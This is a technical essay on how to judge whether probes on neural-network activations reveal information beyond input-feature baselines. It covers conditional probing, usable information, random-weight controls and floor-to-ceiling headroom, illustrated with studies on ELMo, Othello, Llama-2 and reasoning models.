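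A residual AUC therefore does not have to exceed the input-only AUC to count as evidence. Di Cicco describes the length-only score as a reference that the residual probe "must clear". This test is too strict, although the probe passes it, with 0.842 against 0.657. The 19-point gap between the two scores is S(R) − S(X), a fifth difference, and does not measure the size of the gain. In the worked example, this difference would be 0.113 − 0.36 = −0.247. Di Cicco did not train a probe on length and activations together, but such a probe could ignore length and match the raw probe's 0.881, so the conditional gain should be at least about 0.22, apart from estimation error.

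### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues measure the conditional gain directly by training the combined predictor, a method they call conditional probing. They call the baseline difference "baselined probing".

They score each probe by its log loss in bits, so a gain of 0.2 bits means that the average loss is 0.2 bits lower. In these units, conditional probing estimates

I_V(H → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, H)

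where H_V is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in a chosen family V can reach. This is usable information about the target, conditional on the features. Hewitt and colleagues took linear classifiers as the family.

Tests on ELMo show how much the choice of difference between probe scores matters. The tests used ELMo's layer of context-free word embeddings as the input features. The two layers above it take the surrounding sentence into account.

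| Target | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

By the baselined scores, the second layer provides a fifth less information about part of speech than the first. With the embedding included, it provides about a tenth less. The two measures differ by the amount the embedding adds to the activations, which is 0.02 bits for the first layer and 0.04 bits for the second. So about half of the second layer's apparent loss is information that the word itself provides, but that a linear probe can extract less easily from the second layer. For grammatical relations, most of the gap remains after conditioning on the embedding, so the second layer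 does provide less information about them.

In the sentiment row, the first layer's conditional figure is 0.17 bits, slightly below the baselined figure of 0.18. This could not happen with ideal predictors, but the probes were fitted to finite data and scored on separate examples, so a difference of 0.01 bits is weak evidence.

### Conditional probing on an AI agent

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, applied the same test with AUC as the score. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that issues commands to a simulated shop, such as looking up a user and then that user's order. For each pair of commands, a probe predicted whether part of the later command came from the earlier one's output. The data contained 1,129 pairs from 105 conversations.

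Position in the conversation predicts this fairly well, because some steps nearly always follow others. Five numbers describing the positions of the two commands gave an AUC of 0.792. Adding the activations raised it to 0.869, a conditional gain of 0.0775 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127). The activations alone also reached 0.869, so position added nothing to them, and the baseline difference equals the conditional gain.

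Sun and Kazakov also ran the comparison in reverse. A classifier using 36 surface features, including the names of the commands and the overlap between their texts, scored 0.830. Adding those features to the activations improved the AUC by only 0.001. This reverse test takes little effort and, unlike the baseline difference alone, supports the claim that the activations already supply nearly everything these features can contribute to a linear prediction of the target.

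When Sun and Kazakov repeated the position test on the same network with random, untrained weights, adding the activations lowered the AUC to 0.738. Adding activations cannot reduce the information available to the probe, so the drop most likely occurred because the probe had 10,240 extra inputs and too few pairs to learn which of them to ignore. The probe for the trained network has the same problem, so 0.0775 may well understate what that network's activations add.

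The main weakness of conditional probing is that one probe has to learn from a few strong features and thousands of activations at once, so a penalty strong enough to control the activations may also suppress the features. A researcher can ease this by penalising the features less, or by fitting the baseline first and keeping its prediction fixed while adding the activations. Conditional probing needs no first-stage regression and works with any score. Residualising produces vectors that a researcher can inspect and compare across layers, as He and colleagues did with brain recordings. For a classification target, a paper that reports a residual AUC should also report the combined score.

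### A claim of "strictly more" information

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether a single direction in the activations of Qwen3-0.6B separates reasoning tasks from factual recall, and whether that direction remains the same after reinforcement learning. Nabi used 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, matched for distribution of prompt length. One direction separated the two groups as well as a probe on all 1,024 activations. In a version further trained by reinforcement learning, a probe still separated the groups almost perfectly, but the direction had changed considerably, with a cosine similarity to the original that averaged about 0.45 across layers.

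Nabi also compared the activations with a TF-IDF classifier.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.9600 | 0.9911 |
| Activations (best layer) | 0.9975 | 1.0000 |

Nabi concludes from this gap that the activations carry "strictly more separating information" than word statistics. The gap is a baseline difference, and Nabi trained no combined probe. Since the baseline difference is positive, the conclusion would be sound for ideal predictors. It would also follow that the words add nothing, because the activations already separate the two groups perfectly.

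The TF-IDF classifier probably doesn't predict as well as word statistics allow. The AUC gap of 0.0089 is smaller than the variation in the TF-IDF score between test folds, which was 0.0113. The accuracy gap is more convincing, at 16 mistakes compared with 1 over 400 prompts. But in each fold the TF-IDF classifier was trained on only 320 prompts, and it can't use words that don't appear in them. More training prompts might remove many of the 16 mistakes, even though the words in the test prompts would be the same. Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, which may be much better than one trained on 320 prompts.

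The result shows that, with this much training data, the distinction is easier to learn from the activations than from the word counts. It is hard to tell from these prompts whether the activations add anything to the vocabulary, because the word counts alone already give an AUC above 0.99. Nabi treats the strong TF-IDF score as a central limitation and suggests matching the two groups on that score as well as on length. The remaining mathematics problems and trivia questions would be hard to distinguish by word counts, so a combined probe on them would be a much better test.

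## Why activations computed from the input can still predict more than input features

A neural network with fixed weights computes its activations only from its input, so they can't contain information about the target that the full input lacks. A predictor with no limits would therefore gain nothing from the activations if it already had the full input. Yet probes often predict a target better when they receive activations as well as input features. This can happen because the features describe the input only partially and the probe is a simple predictor fitted to limited data.

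### The data-processing inequality

Write Z for the full input. Shannon's mutual information, I(Y; Z), is the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about the target, for an ideal predictor that already knows all the true probabilities. The information in Z and H together splits in two ways:

I(Y; Z, H) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; H | Z)

I(Y; Z, H) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; Z | H)

In a deterministic network, Z determines H, so I(Y; H | Z) = 0 and the first line reduces to I(Y; Z). No term can be negative, so the second line gives I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; Z). This is the data-processing inequality, which means that computing on data cannot add information about another variable.

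Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They also assumed, ignoring rounding in real computers, that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. The computation is then reversible, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

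By the same reasoning, if the features X are computed from the input Z, then I(Y; H | X) ≤ I(Y; Z | X), so the activations H can add at most the information about Y that the rest of the input adds. If X is the whole input, they add no information. A gain therefore means that the features omit information about Y or that the predictors are not ideal.

### What can produce a gain

The simplest reason is that the features omit part of the input. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have identical word counts, but a language model's activations at the last word will differ. If the target depends on who was bitten, no predictor built on word counts, however flexible, can match a good probe on those activations.

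Complete features can still leave a gain when the first-stage regression cannot express how the network combines them, as in the product example below.

A gain can also come from knowledge stored in the network's weights. Suppose the target is whether statements such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" are true. The text determines the answer, so Shannon's ideal predictor can predict it from the text alone. But a text classifier trained on 300 such statements can't learn the capital of a country they never mention. The network may have learned that capital during its original training, and its activations may differ between true and false statements in a way that a probe can learn from other countries. The weights are the same for every statement, so they add no Shannon information about any one of them.

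Pimentel and colleagues' results in Tamil give some idea of how large this effect can be. They trained neural-network probes to predict parts of speech from about 6,300 words of text. A vector that only identified the word left 1.57 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech, while a fastText embedding, a word vector learned beforehand from a large collection of text, left 0.47 bits. Provided every word has its own vector, these two inputs carry the same Shannon information, so the difference of 1.10 bits must come from what fastText had already learned. In Czech, with nearly 1.2 million training words, the difference was only 0.24 bits. The languages differ in other ways too, but we would expect a smaller difference in Czech if more training data lets the probe learn for itself what fastText supplies.

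In Tamil, BERT's activations left 0.58 bits of uncertainty. They therefore appear to give 0.99 bits more information than the word's identity but 0.11 bits less than fastText. The true gain can't be negative if the activations determine the word, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute such negative gains to the finite training data.

### When the activations depend on more than "the input"

The data-processing argument requires the activations to be a function of whatever the researcher calls the input. This fails when the model writes out its reasoning but only the prompt counts as the input, as it did for the text classifier in *Why2Speak*. A model usually samples each token of its reasoning from its predicted probabilities, so the activations afterwards can predict the final answer better than any predictor that sees only the prompt. If the written reasoning also counts as input, the activations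 can no longer predict more than the best predictor that sees the input.

Earlier context causes the same problem. If a researcher probes the fifth turn of a conversation but computes features from the fifth message alone, the activations also reflect the first four messages.

Noise inside the network, such as randomly switching off some units while it runs, can help the activations predict the model's own output because it affects both, but it can't help them predict an independent fact about the world. The random draw of the next token doesn't weaken the bound, because it happens after the network has computed the activations.

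### The product example

Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent input features, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The network has one activation, which equals the target:

h = y = x₁ · x₂

The covariance of h with x₁ is the average of x₁² · x₂. This equals the average of x₂, which is zero. By symmetry, the covariance with x₂ is also zero. The first-stage regression therefore has slopes of zero, and subtracting its prediction leaves h unchanged. If the researcher adds the product x₁ · x₂ as a third feature, the regression predicts h perfectly.

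| Features removed | R² of input-only baseline | Residual | R² of probe on residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | x₁ · x₂ | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₁ · x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The residual R² of 1 in the first row is good evidence that the network did useful computation, since it turned two numbers that a linear predictor can't use into one that it can. But it is not evidence that the activation contains information missing from the input, since anyone with x₁ and x₂ can multiply them.

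A flexible first stage, such as a decision tree, would have the same effect as adding the product. With the full input, unlimited data and enough flexibility, the first stage would reproduce any deterministic network's activations exactly, and the residual would be zero whatever the network had learned. Residualising is informative only because the first stage is weaker than the network, so any report of a residual gain needs to describe the first stage.

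A trained transformer shows the same effect on a larger scale. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained one on 32-token sequences generated from a tree, in which each hidden symbol expands into two symbols on the level below. They regressed its activations on the identities of all 63 symbols in the tree, including the 32 tokens. These features contained the entire input, but the linear regression still left a residual, which is the part of the activations that depends on combinations of symbols. They then measured how similar the activations were at different positions in the sequence. In the fourth layer, the hidden symbols they had singled out on theoretical grounds accounted for 55% to 95% of this similarity, and most of the remainder came from the residual. They did not probe the residual, so it is unclear what it would predict.

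### Usable information

Shannon information can't describe what the network gained in the product example, because it credits x₁ and x₂ with the answer from the start. Usable information, the quantity that conditional probing estimates, can do so. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it formally:

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

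H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true value y given x, ∅ means no input, and "inf" is the lowest value that predictors in V can approach. The family V must allow its predictors to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. If V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a suitable fixed variance, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target. In the product example, if V contains logistic regressions, x₁ and x₂ together provide 0 bits of usable information about y, and h provides 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both cases.

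The standard illustration is an encrypted document. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the encrypted and plain versions contain the same Shannon information about the document's topic. But an ordinary text classifier can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information without adding Shannon information. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a language model similarly makes the information in a sentence more usable. They note that giving every sentence its own serial number would preserve as much Shannon information as BERT's activations do, but nobody would train a classifier on the serial numbers.

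This answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection to probing if the researcher cares about what a particular family of predictors can extract. They recommend studying "ease of extraction" and mention Xu and colleagues' theory as a possible way to formalise it.

However, usable information only partly captures the advantage of knowledge stored in the model's weights, because it ignores how much data a researcher would need to find the best predictor. In the example of capitals, a linear classifier with one feature for every pairing of country and city could label every statement correctly. The text therefore contains all the usable information for that family of classifiers, but a classifier trained on 300 examples could learn only a few of the correct weights. Xu and colleagues prove that sample estimates of usable information approach the true value as the sample grows. The error typically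 shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and it is larger for more complex families. A measured gain may thus combine computation that the family can't perform with knowledge that the baseline couldn't learn from so few examples. Refitting the input-only baseline on more examples helps to separate the two, because continued improvement would show that the baseline had too little data.

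### Why an untrained network can also show a gain

A unit can compute something useful without training. For example, a single unit with arbitrary weights might compute 0.3x₁ − 0.8x₂ and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Regressing its output on x₁ and x₂ gives the following.

| x₁ | x₂ | Activation | Prediction | Residual | Target x₁ · x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 1 |
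| 1 | −1 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 1 |

The residual is always −0.15 times the target, so a linear probe on it has an R² of 1. The same is true of nearly any other choice of weights. With weights a and b, the residual is

R = (|a + b| − |a − b|) / 4 · x₁ · x₂

which is a nonzero multiple of the target unless one of the weights is zero. Nobody trained this unit to multiply, but its bend at zero mixes the two features, and the linear regression removes everything except their product.

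A wide layer of random units contains thousands of such mixtures, which a linear probe can combine to approximate many functions of the input. A random transformer also mixes information between positions, so its activations at the last token depend on earlier words that the researcher's features may omit. An untrained network, which has no learned knowledge, can therefore still show a gain from omitted features and from combinations of features.

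The researcher therefore needs a random-weights control, which repeats the whole procedure on an untrained network with the same architecture, using the same features, first stage and probe. Only the part of the gain that exceeds the control's is evidence that training had an effect. In Sun and Kazakov's study of an AI agent, adding the random network's activations lowered the score, so random features alone are unlikely to explain the gain they found. Even a gain clearly above the control's doesn't show whether training gave the network knowledge or only a more convenient arrangement of the input.

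### Predicting reasoning failures from text and from activations

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) combine the data-processing argument with an empirical comparison. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models reason at length before answering, and the probes use activations recorded during that reasoning.

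The study proves that, with enough data, the output of a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct approaches the probability of success given the activations. This equals the probability of success given the text so far only if the activations preserve everything in the text that bears on success, and the study does not test whether they do.

They also prove a limit for targets that depend on what the model will write next, such as the highest chance of success at the current step or any later step of the attempt. Later steps involve random draws, so no function of the text so far can recover this value exactly unless the text already settles it. The limit also applies to a probe on the activations, because the activations are a function of the text. The probe can still estimate the value's average over the random draws. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how much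 the value varies for a given text, so they don't use this limit to explain their probes' failures.

The empirical comparison uses a baseline built from eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks or abandons its work, where the answer appears, and how long the sentences are. The scores below are AUCs for predicting whether the final answer is correct.

| Predictor | 4B model | 8B model |
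|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on text features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Gradient boosting on text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe on activations | 0.814 | 0.809 |

Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues required a probe to beat the strongest text-based baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations. The probe beat gradient boosting by about 0.035 on the smaller model and 0.036 on the larger, so it fell short on both, though the confidence intervals exclude zero. Against logistic regression, it would have passed on both, with advantages of 0.059 and 0.071. Combinations of the eleven features that a linear baseline can't express accounted for between 40% and 50% of that apparent advantage.

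Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features raised the AUC of gradient boosting by 0.037 and 0.041. The activations therefore improve on these features, but eleven numbers describe very little of a long piece of reasoning, and a richer description might remove the gain. However, the comparison may also understate the gain. Because of an indexing error, the probe used activations from before the final step for about half the attempts, so it may have missed text that the baseline's features covered.

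The probes did worse at locating the step after which an attempt could no longer succeed. On the smaller model, a probe trained for this came within two steps of the correct one 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the length of the attempt. The labels came from a few trial continuations at each step, so noise in them may have hidden a real advantage.

Another result shows why a random control should match the width of the network's representation. Subhnil and colleagues tried to distinguish problems that the model could not solve from those where a single step ruined the attempt. On the larger model, a classifier using activations scored 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best baseline without them. The score rose to 0.721 when they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that expand the model's internal activity into many more numbers, most of them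 zero. The transcoders also compute their output from the text, through the model, so they can't have added Shannon information about the problem. But they supplied 983,040 numbers per attempt instead of 24,576, and Subhnil and colleagues suspect the extra width explains part of the improvement. They did not test a random encoding of the same width, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on what the transcoders had learned.

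## How the choice of input features changes the result

Any gain over input features depends on which features the researcher removes. The same raw score can also mean different things on different datasets, because the features may predict the target well on one and badly on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes placing every probe score between two reference points, one for the chosen features and one for the full input.

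### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor is the best score that any predictor could reach from the chosen features X. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input Z. For R², they are

floor = 1 − E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y | Z)] / Var(Y)

Var(Y | X) is the variance that remains in the target among examples with the same features. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. No probe on a deterministic network's activations can beat the ceiling, because the network computes them from the input. A probe can score below the floor, but a score has to exceed the floor before it counts, by itself, as evidence of information beyond the features. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

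U = [S(H) − floor] / [ceiling − floor]

Garg applied this to scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. A sequencing machine counts molecules from each gene in each cell. The counts vary partly because the cells themselves differ and partly because of sequencing depth, which is how thoroughly the machine samples each cell. The probe's target was how precisely a gene's average activity can be measured from a set of cells, which depends on both sources of variation. Garg used only depth for the input features.

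| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (10k) | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Blood cells, several donors (20k) | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Breast tumour | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Lung tumour | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The probe scores much higher on the first dataset than on the second, but it recovers a similar share of the gap between floor and ceiling on both. The raw scores differ mostly because depth predicts the target better in the first dataset. Garg compressed scGPT's activations to 64 numbers before probing but used all the features for the floor and ceiling, so these shares may understate what the activations contain.

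U compares a probe on the activations alone with the floor, so it has the same weakness as the baseline difference. Garg therefore also defines a version that starts from the conditional gain:

U_cond = [S(X, H) − floor] / [ceiling − floor]

With ideal predictors, U can't exceed U_cond, and U_cond can't exceed 1. If the ceiling is 1, U_cond is the partial R². If the ceiling is lower, the same gain over the same floor is a larger share of the headroom. With a floor of 0.5, a conditional gain of 0.2 is 40% of the headroom if the full input determines the target (a ceiling of 1), but 80% if the ceiling is 0.75.

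### Two ways to lose headroom

Suppose the target depends on the features and on an unobserved variable W, which the network must infer from the rest of the input. If the target stops depending on W, the features alone predict it almost perfectly, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. If the input stops revealing W, nothing can predict the part of the target that depends on it, and the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg proves a bound for each case:

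headroom ≤ s² · E[Var(W | X)] / Var(Y)

headroom ≤ M² · I(W; Z | X) / (2 · Var(Y))

Here s is the most that the target can change per unit of W, and M is the widest range the target can cover as W varies with the features held fixed. I(W; Z | X) is the information, in nats, that the full input adds about W (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A small value of either s or I(W; Z | X) is enough to remove the headroom.

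Garg's main test case is meta-analysis, in which a statistician pools many studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and a sampling variance σ², which is smaller for larger studies. The true effect also varies between studies, with an unreported variance τ². The correct weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²). Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect from 32 studies, then probed them for the logarithm of the studies' total weight. The input features were the sampling variances, while the full input also included the studies' estimates, whose scatter provides the only information about τ².

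If a study's sampling variance is 0.05, raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 cuts its weight from 20 to 1.8, so the target depends heavily on τ². If the sampling variance is 5, the same change only cuts the weight from 0.20 to 0.18, so the features nearly determine the target. Large sampling variances also make τ² harder to infer, because noise then produces most of the scatter. A study's information about τ² is proportional to 1/(σ² + τ²)², so doubling the total variance cuts that information to a quarter.

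### A smaller gain without a worse representation

Garg then tested the trained transformers on data where sampling variance dominates. Sampling variance made up a median of 31% of a study's total variance in the original data and 71% in the new data. The figures below are for the largest transformer and use linear regression for every predictor. Each is an average over five training runs, so subtracting or dividing the rows won't give exactly the reported values.

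| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Features and activations together | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| U_cond | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the shifted data, the conditional gain and the headroom both fell by about half. Less information was available, and the activations captured the same share of it as before. A researcher who looked only at the conditional gain would probably miss this and conclude that the activations had become about half as informative.

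The share of 0.95 is relative to what a linear regression can extract from 114 input features. Because Garg simulated the data, the true ceiling can be computed by numerical integration. For the original data it is 0.82, well above the regression's 0.63. The conditional gain of 0.58 is only about 72% of the true headroom of 0.81. For the shifted data, the gain is about 83% of the true headroom of 0.37. The absolute shares therefore depend heavily on how well the researcher estimates the ceiling, but the share did not fall with either ceiling. Using the true reference points and the best of several linear and nonlinear probes, Garg found that U went from 0.78 to 0.82, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

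The true floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, while the true ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The gap between them therefore shrank mostly because the input contained less information about τ². Garg confirmed this by probing for τ² itself. The floor for τ² is always zero, because the sampling variances contain no information about it, and its ceiling fell from 0.76 to 0.40.

The transformer's own predictions did get worse. Its squared error was 12 times higher on the shifted data, and it went from 3% above the error of a reference method that knows τ² to about twice the reference method's error. Garg didn't compute the lowest error achievable without knowing τ², so it is unclear how much of the increase was avoidable. The transformer may have kept the information about the weights and used it badly.

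### Published language-model probes

For published language-model probes, Garg computed floors from the input text alone. In three of the four cases, the features were short sequences of letters or words, and the floor was the best score among several predictors trained on them. These features retain nearly everything in a short text, so with unlimited training data the floor might come close to the ceiling. The measured headroom mostly reflects what the predictors couldn't learn from the probe's training examples, including any knowledge stored in the language model's weights.

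Garg could not estimate the ceilings for these three cases and set them to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A floor that is too low raises U. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.88 recovers 69% of the headroom above a floor of 0.61, but if a better text-based predictor raised the floor to 0.70, the share would fall to 60%. The shares are therefore approximate, and when the raw score and floor are close, comparing them directly is more reliable.

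Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news headlines. Garg's baseline uses only the sequences of two to four characters in each name as input features.

| Target | Floor | 7B probe | U | 70B probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
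| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Films, books and songs | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The smaller model's probe scores 0.79 for both historical figures and creative works, but it recovers 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for creative works. Spelling predicts location surprisingly well, partly because some of the strings name the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The world probes still beat spelling by a wide margin.

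The New York City probes don't clearly score above the spelling floor. The larger model's score of 0.36 lies inside the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's score lies below that interval. Borough names and numbers in the strings could account for either score, so these scores are not evidence of a map of the city. They also don't show that the activations add nothing to the spelling, because Garg used the published scores and didn't train a probe on both together.

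Marks and Tegmark found directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, a classifier given only the wording scores close to chance. On two datasets that compare numbers, it scores 0.97 and 0.99, so a high probe score on those two is little evidence that the activations predict truth beyond the wording. The transfer tests are much better evidence. Garg trained the wording classifier on the two number datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where it scored 0.49. The published probes, trained on the same two datasets, scored 0.97.

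Transfer can also lower the floor far below chance. A wording classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another had zero accuracy on statements that one number is smaller, because the same pairs of numbers have the opposite label. The probes scored 0.07 on one model and 0.55 on the other. Garg doesn't compute U in such cases, since a floor of zero accuracy doesn't mean the wording is uninformative.

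**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Predicting these attributes from the wording of the conversation alone gives a floor of 0.92 to 0.98, and each activation probe's accuracy falls within its floor's confidence interval. U is nearly meaningless here because the floors are so close to perfect accuracy. For education, a probe accuracy of 0.96 and a floor of 0.97 give a U of −0.24.

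Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was bound to reveal that attribute. Some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote them. A wording classifier trained on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations scored between 0.76 and 0.90. Testing whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users would require conversations that don't reveal the attribute.

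### From sparse features to rich ones

There is often no single correct set of features to remove. Garg recommends choosing the features based on the scientific question, before looking at any probe scores. Where several choices are defensible, Garg recommends reporting results for a nested series of feature sets, each containing the one before. Adding features cannot lower the true floor, so the series shows at what point, if any, a claim stops holding.

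The fourth published case, Othello, shows how much the choice of features matters. Players take turns placing discs on a board, and each move flips any opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Li and colleagues had trained a transformer on lists of moves and probed it for the state of each square. The moves determine the board exactly, so here the ceiling really is 1. Garg used three sets of features, none of which involves working out which discs flip.

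| Features | Floor | U, linear probe | U, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Also whether someone played there recently | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

In this table, a linear probe predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with 0.74 accuracy. It recovers a third of the headroom over the sparsest features, which looks like modest evidence that the model tracks the board. When the comparison is with the richest features, the probe is less accurate than assuming each disc keeps the colour it was placed with, so the share of headroom recovered is negative. This is partly because the floor came from gradient-boosted trees while the probe was linear. But when all the predictors were linear, adding the activations to the richest features changed accuracy by −0.001, so the linear probe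 still provides no evidence that the model tracks flips.

The result is very different if the target is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The richest features give almost the same floor, 0.81, but a linear probe reaches 0.99 and recovers 92% of the headroom. The conditional gain with linear predictors is 0.18. The model evidently does compute the flips. A disc's colour depends on both its relative ownership and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two, just as it can't multiply two features.

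In other cases, richer features hardly change the result. Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a model for tabular data, to predict the gap between two energy levels of a molecule, then probed it for each level separately. The first set of features gave the molecule's composition and charge. Three further sets added its overall shape, its polarity, and properties such as heat capacity. The share of headroom recovered fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for one level and from 0.86 to 0.82 for the other. The three text baselines in *Structured but Silent*, which range from word counts to sentence embeddings, differed by less than half a percentage point on its misleading requests. Such small differences are reassuring only about features similar to those tested, and a quite different description of the text could still change the result.

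Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports a series in which the gain almost disappears. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin gave it logic questions and probed its activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. On a set of 1,164 questions, adding the activations raised the AUC by:

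- 0.153 over the model's confidence in the tokens it had written;
- 0.053 over confidence plus six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof;
- 0.014 over a TF-IDF classifier that reads the prompt and the same 48 tokens, with question difficulty included in both predictors.

Kirin fixed the second comparison in advance, after finding on an earlier set of questions that difficulty might explain the result. The comparison's 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.006 to 0.109, because the test data contained only 59 wrong answers. Part of the fall from 0.153 may also come from a change in how Kirin combined the activations with the other features.

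Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds every property of the question fixed, including unmeasured ones. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for confidence and the six facts. So the activations predict something beyond difficulty. But a TF-IDF classifier given the same tokens reached 75%, so the activations may contain nothing that the visible text lacks.

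The same features can give different results if the researcher compresses them. *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether the middle layers of models trained on brain recordings add anything to the final layer, so the final layer supplies the features to remove. When the researchers compressed both to 200 dimensions, the residuals from the middle layers improved the predictions of two models by 9.57% and 8.96% on one dataset. When they kept the final layer at full size, the improvements shrank to 1.22% and 0.48%. With both at full size, the changes were −0.16% and 0.25%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from information that compression had removed from the final layer. A paper that residualises on an embedding should report the embedding's dimension, and preferably the result without compression.

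### When the features contain the answer

Rich features bring the opposite risk, over-adjustment, which means removing what the researcher hoped to find. Suppose Garg had added a fourth set of Othello features, computed by applying the flips. These features would give the exact board, so the floor would be 1, the headroom would be zero, and no probe could show a gain, however well the model tracked the board. The moves determine these features just as they determine the simpler ones, so a feature computed from the input can still be unsafe to remove.

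*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's places to test how much geography static word embeddings already contain. These embeddings assign each word one vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. That is no higher than Garg's spelling baseline, although the two studies used different predictors and slightly different sets of places. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles did much better, with an R² of 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The model therefore closes only about half of the gap between the article vectors and a perfect R² of 1.

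Residualising on the article vectors is a suitable way to test whether the model's geographic information goes beyond associations between words. It is unsuitable for testing whether the model can work out which place a name refers to, because each vector already belongs to one identified place.

Barenholtz also residualised Llama-2-7B's activations on the static word embeddings. This removed at most a third of the variance, but R² for the coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect, so the amount removed does not explain the fall. Most of the information the linear probe used is also in the word embeddings.

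Barenholtz then residualised the activations on the country of each place instead, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. Country alone explains 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, so the residual R² could be at most 0.04. The low R² therefore doesn't show that the activations contain no geographic information beyond country.

The residuals retained a good deal of information about location. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated with the true latitude at 0.55 and with the true longitude at 0.53. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variance within countries, and that variance is about 0.04 of the total. The result therefore looks substantial as a share of the variance left to explain, but negligible as a share of all the variance, at roughly 0.01.

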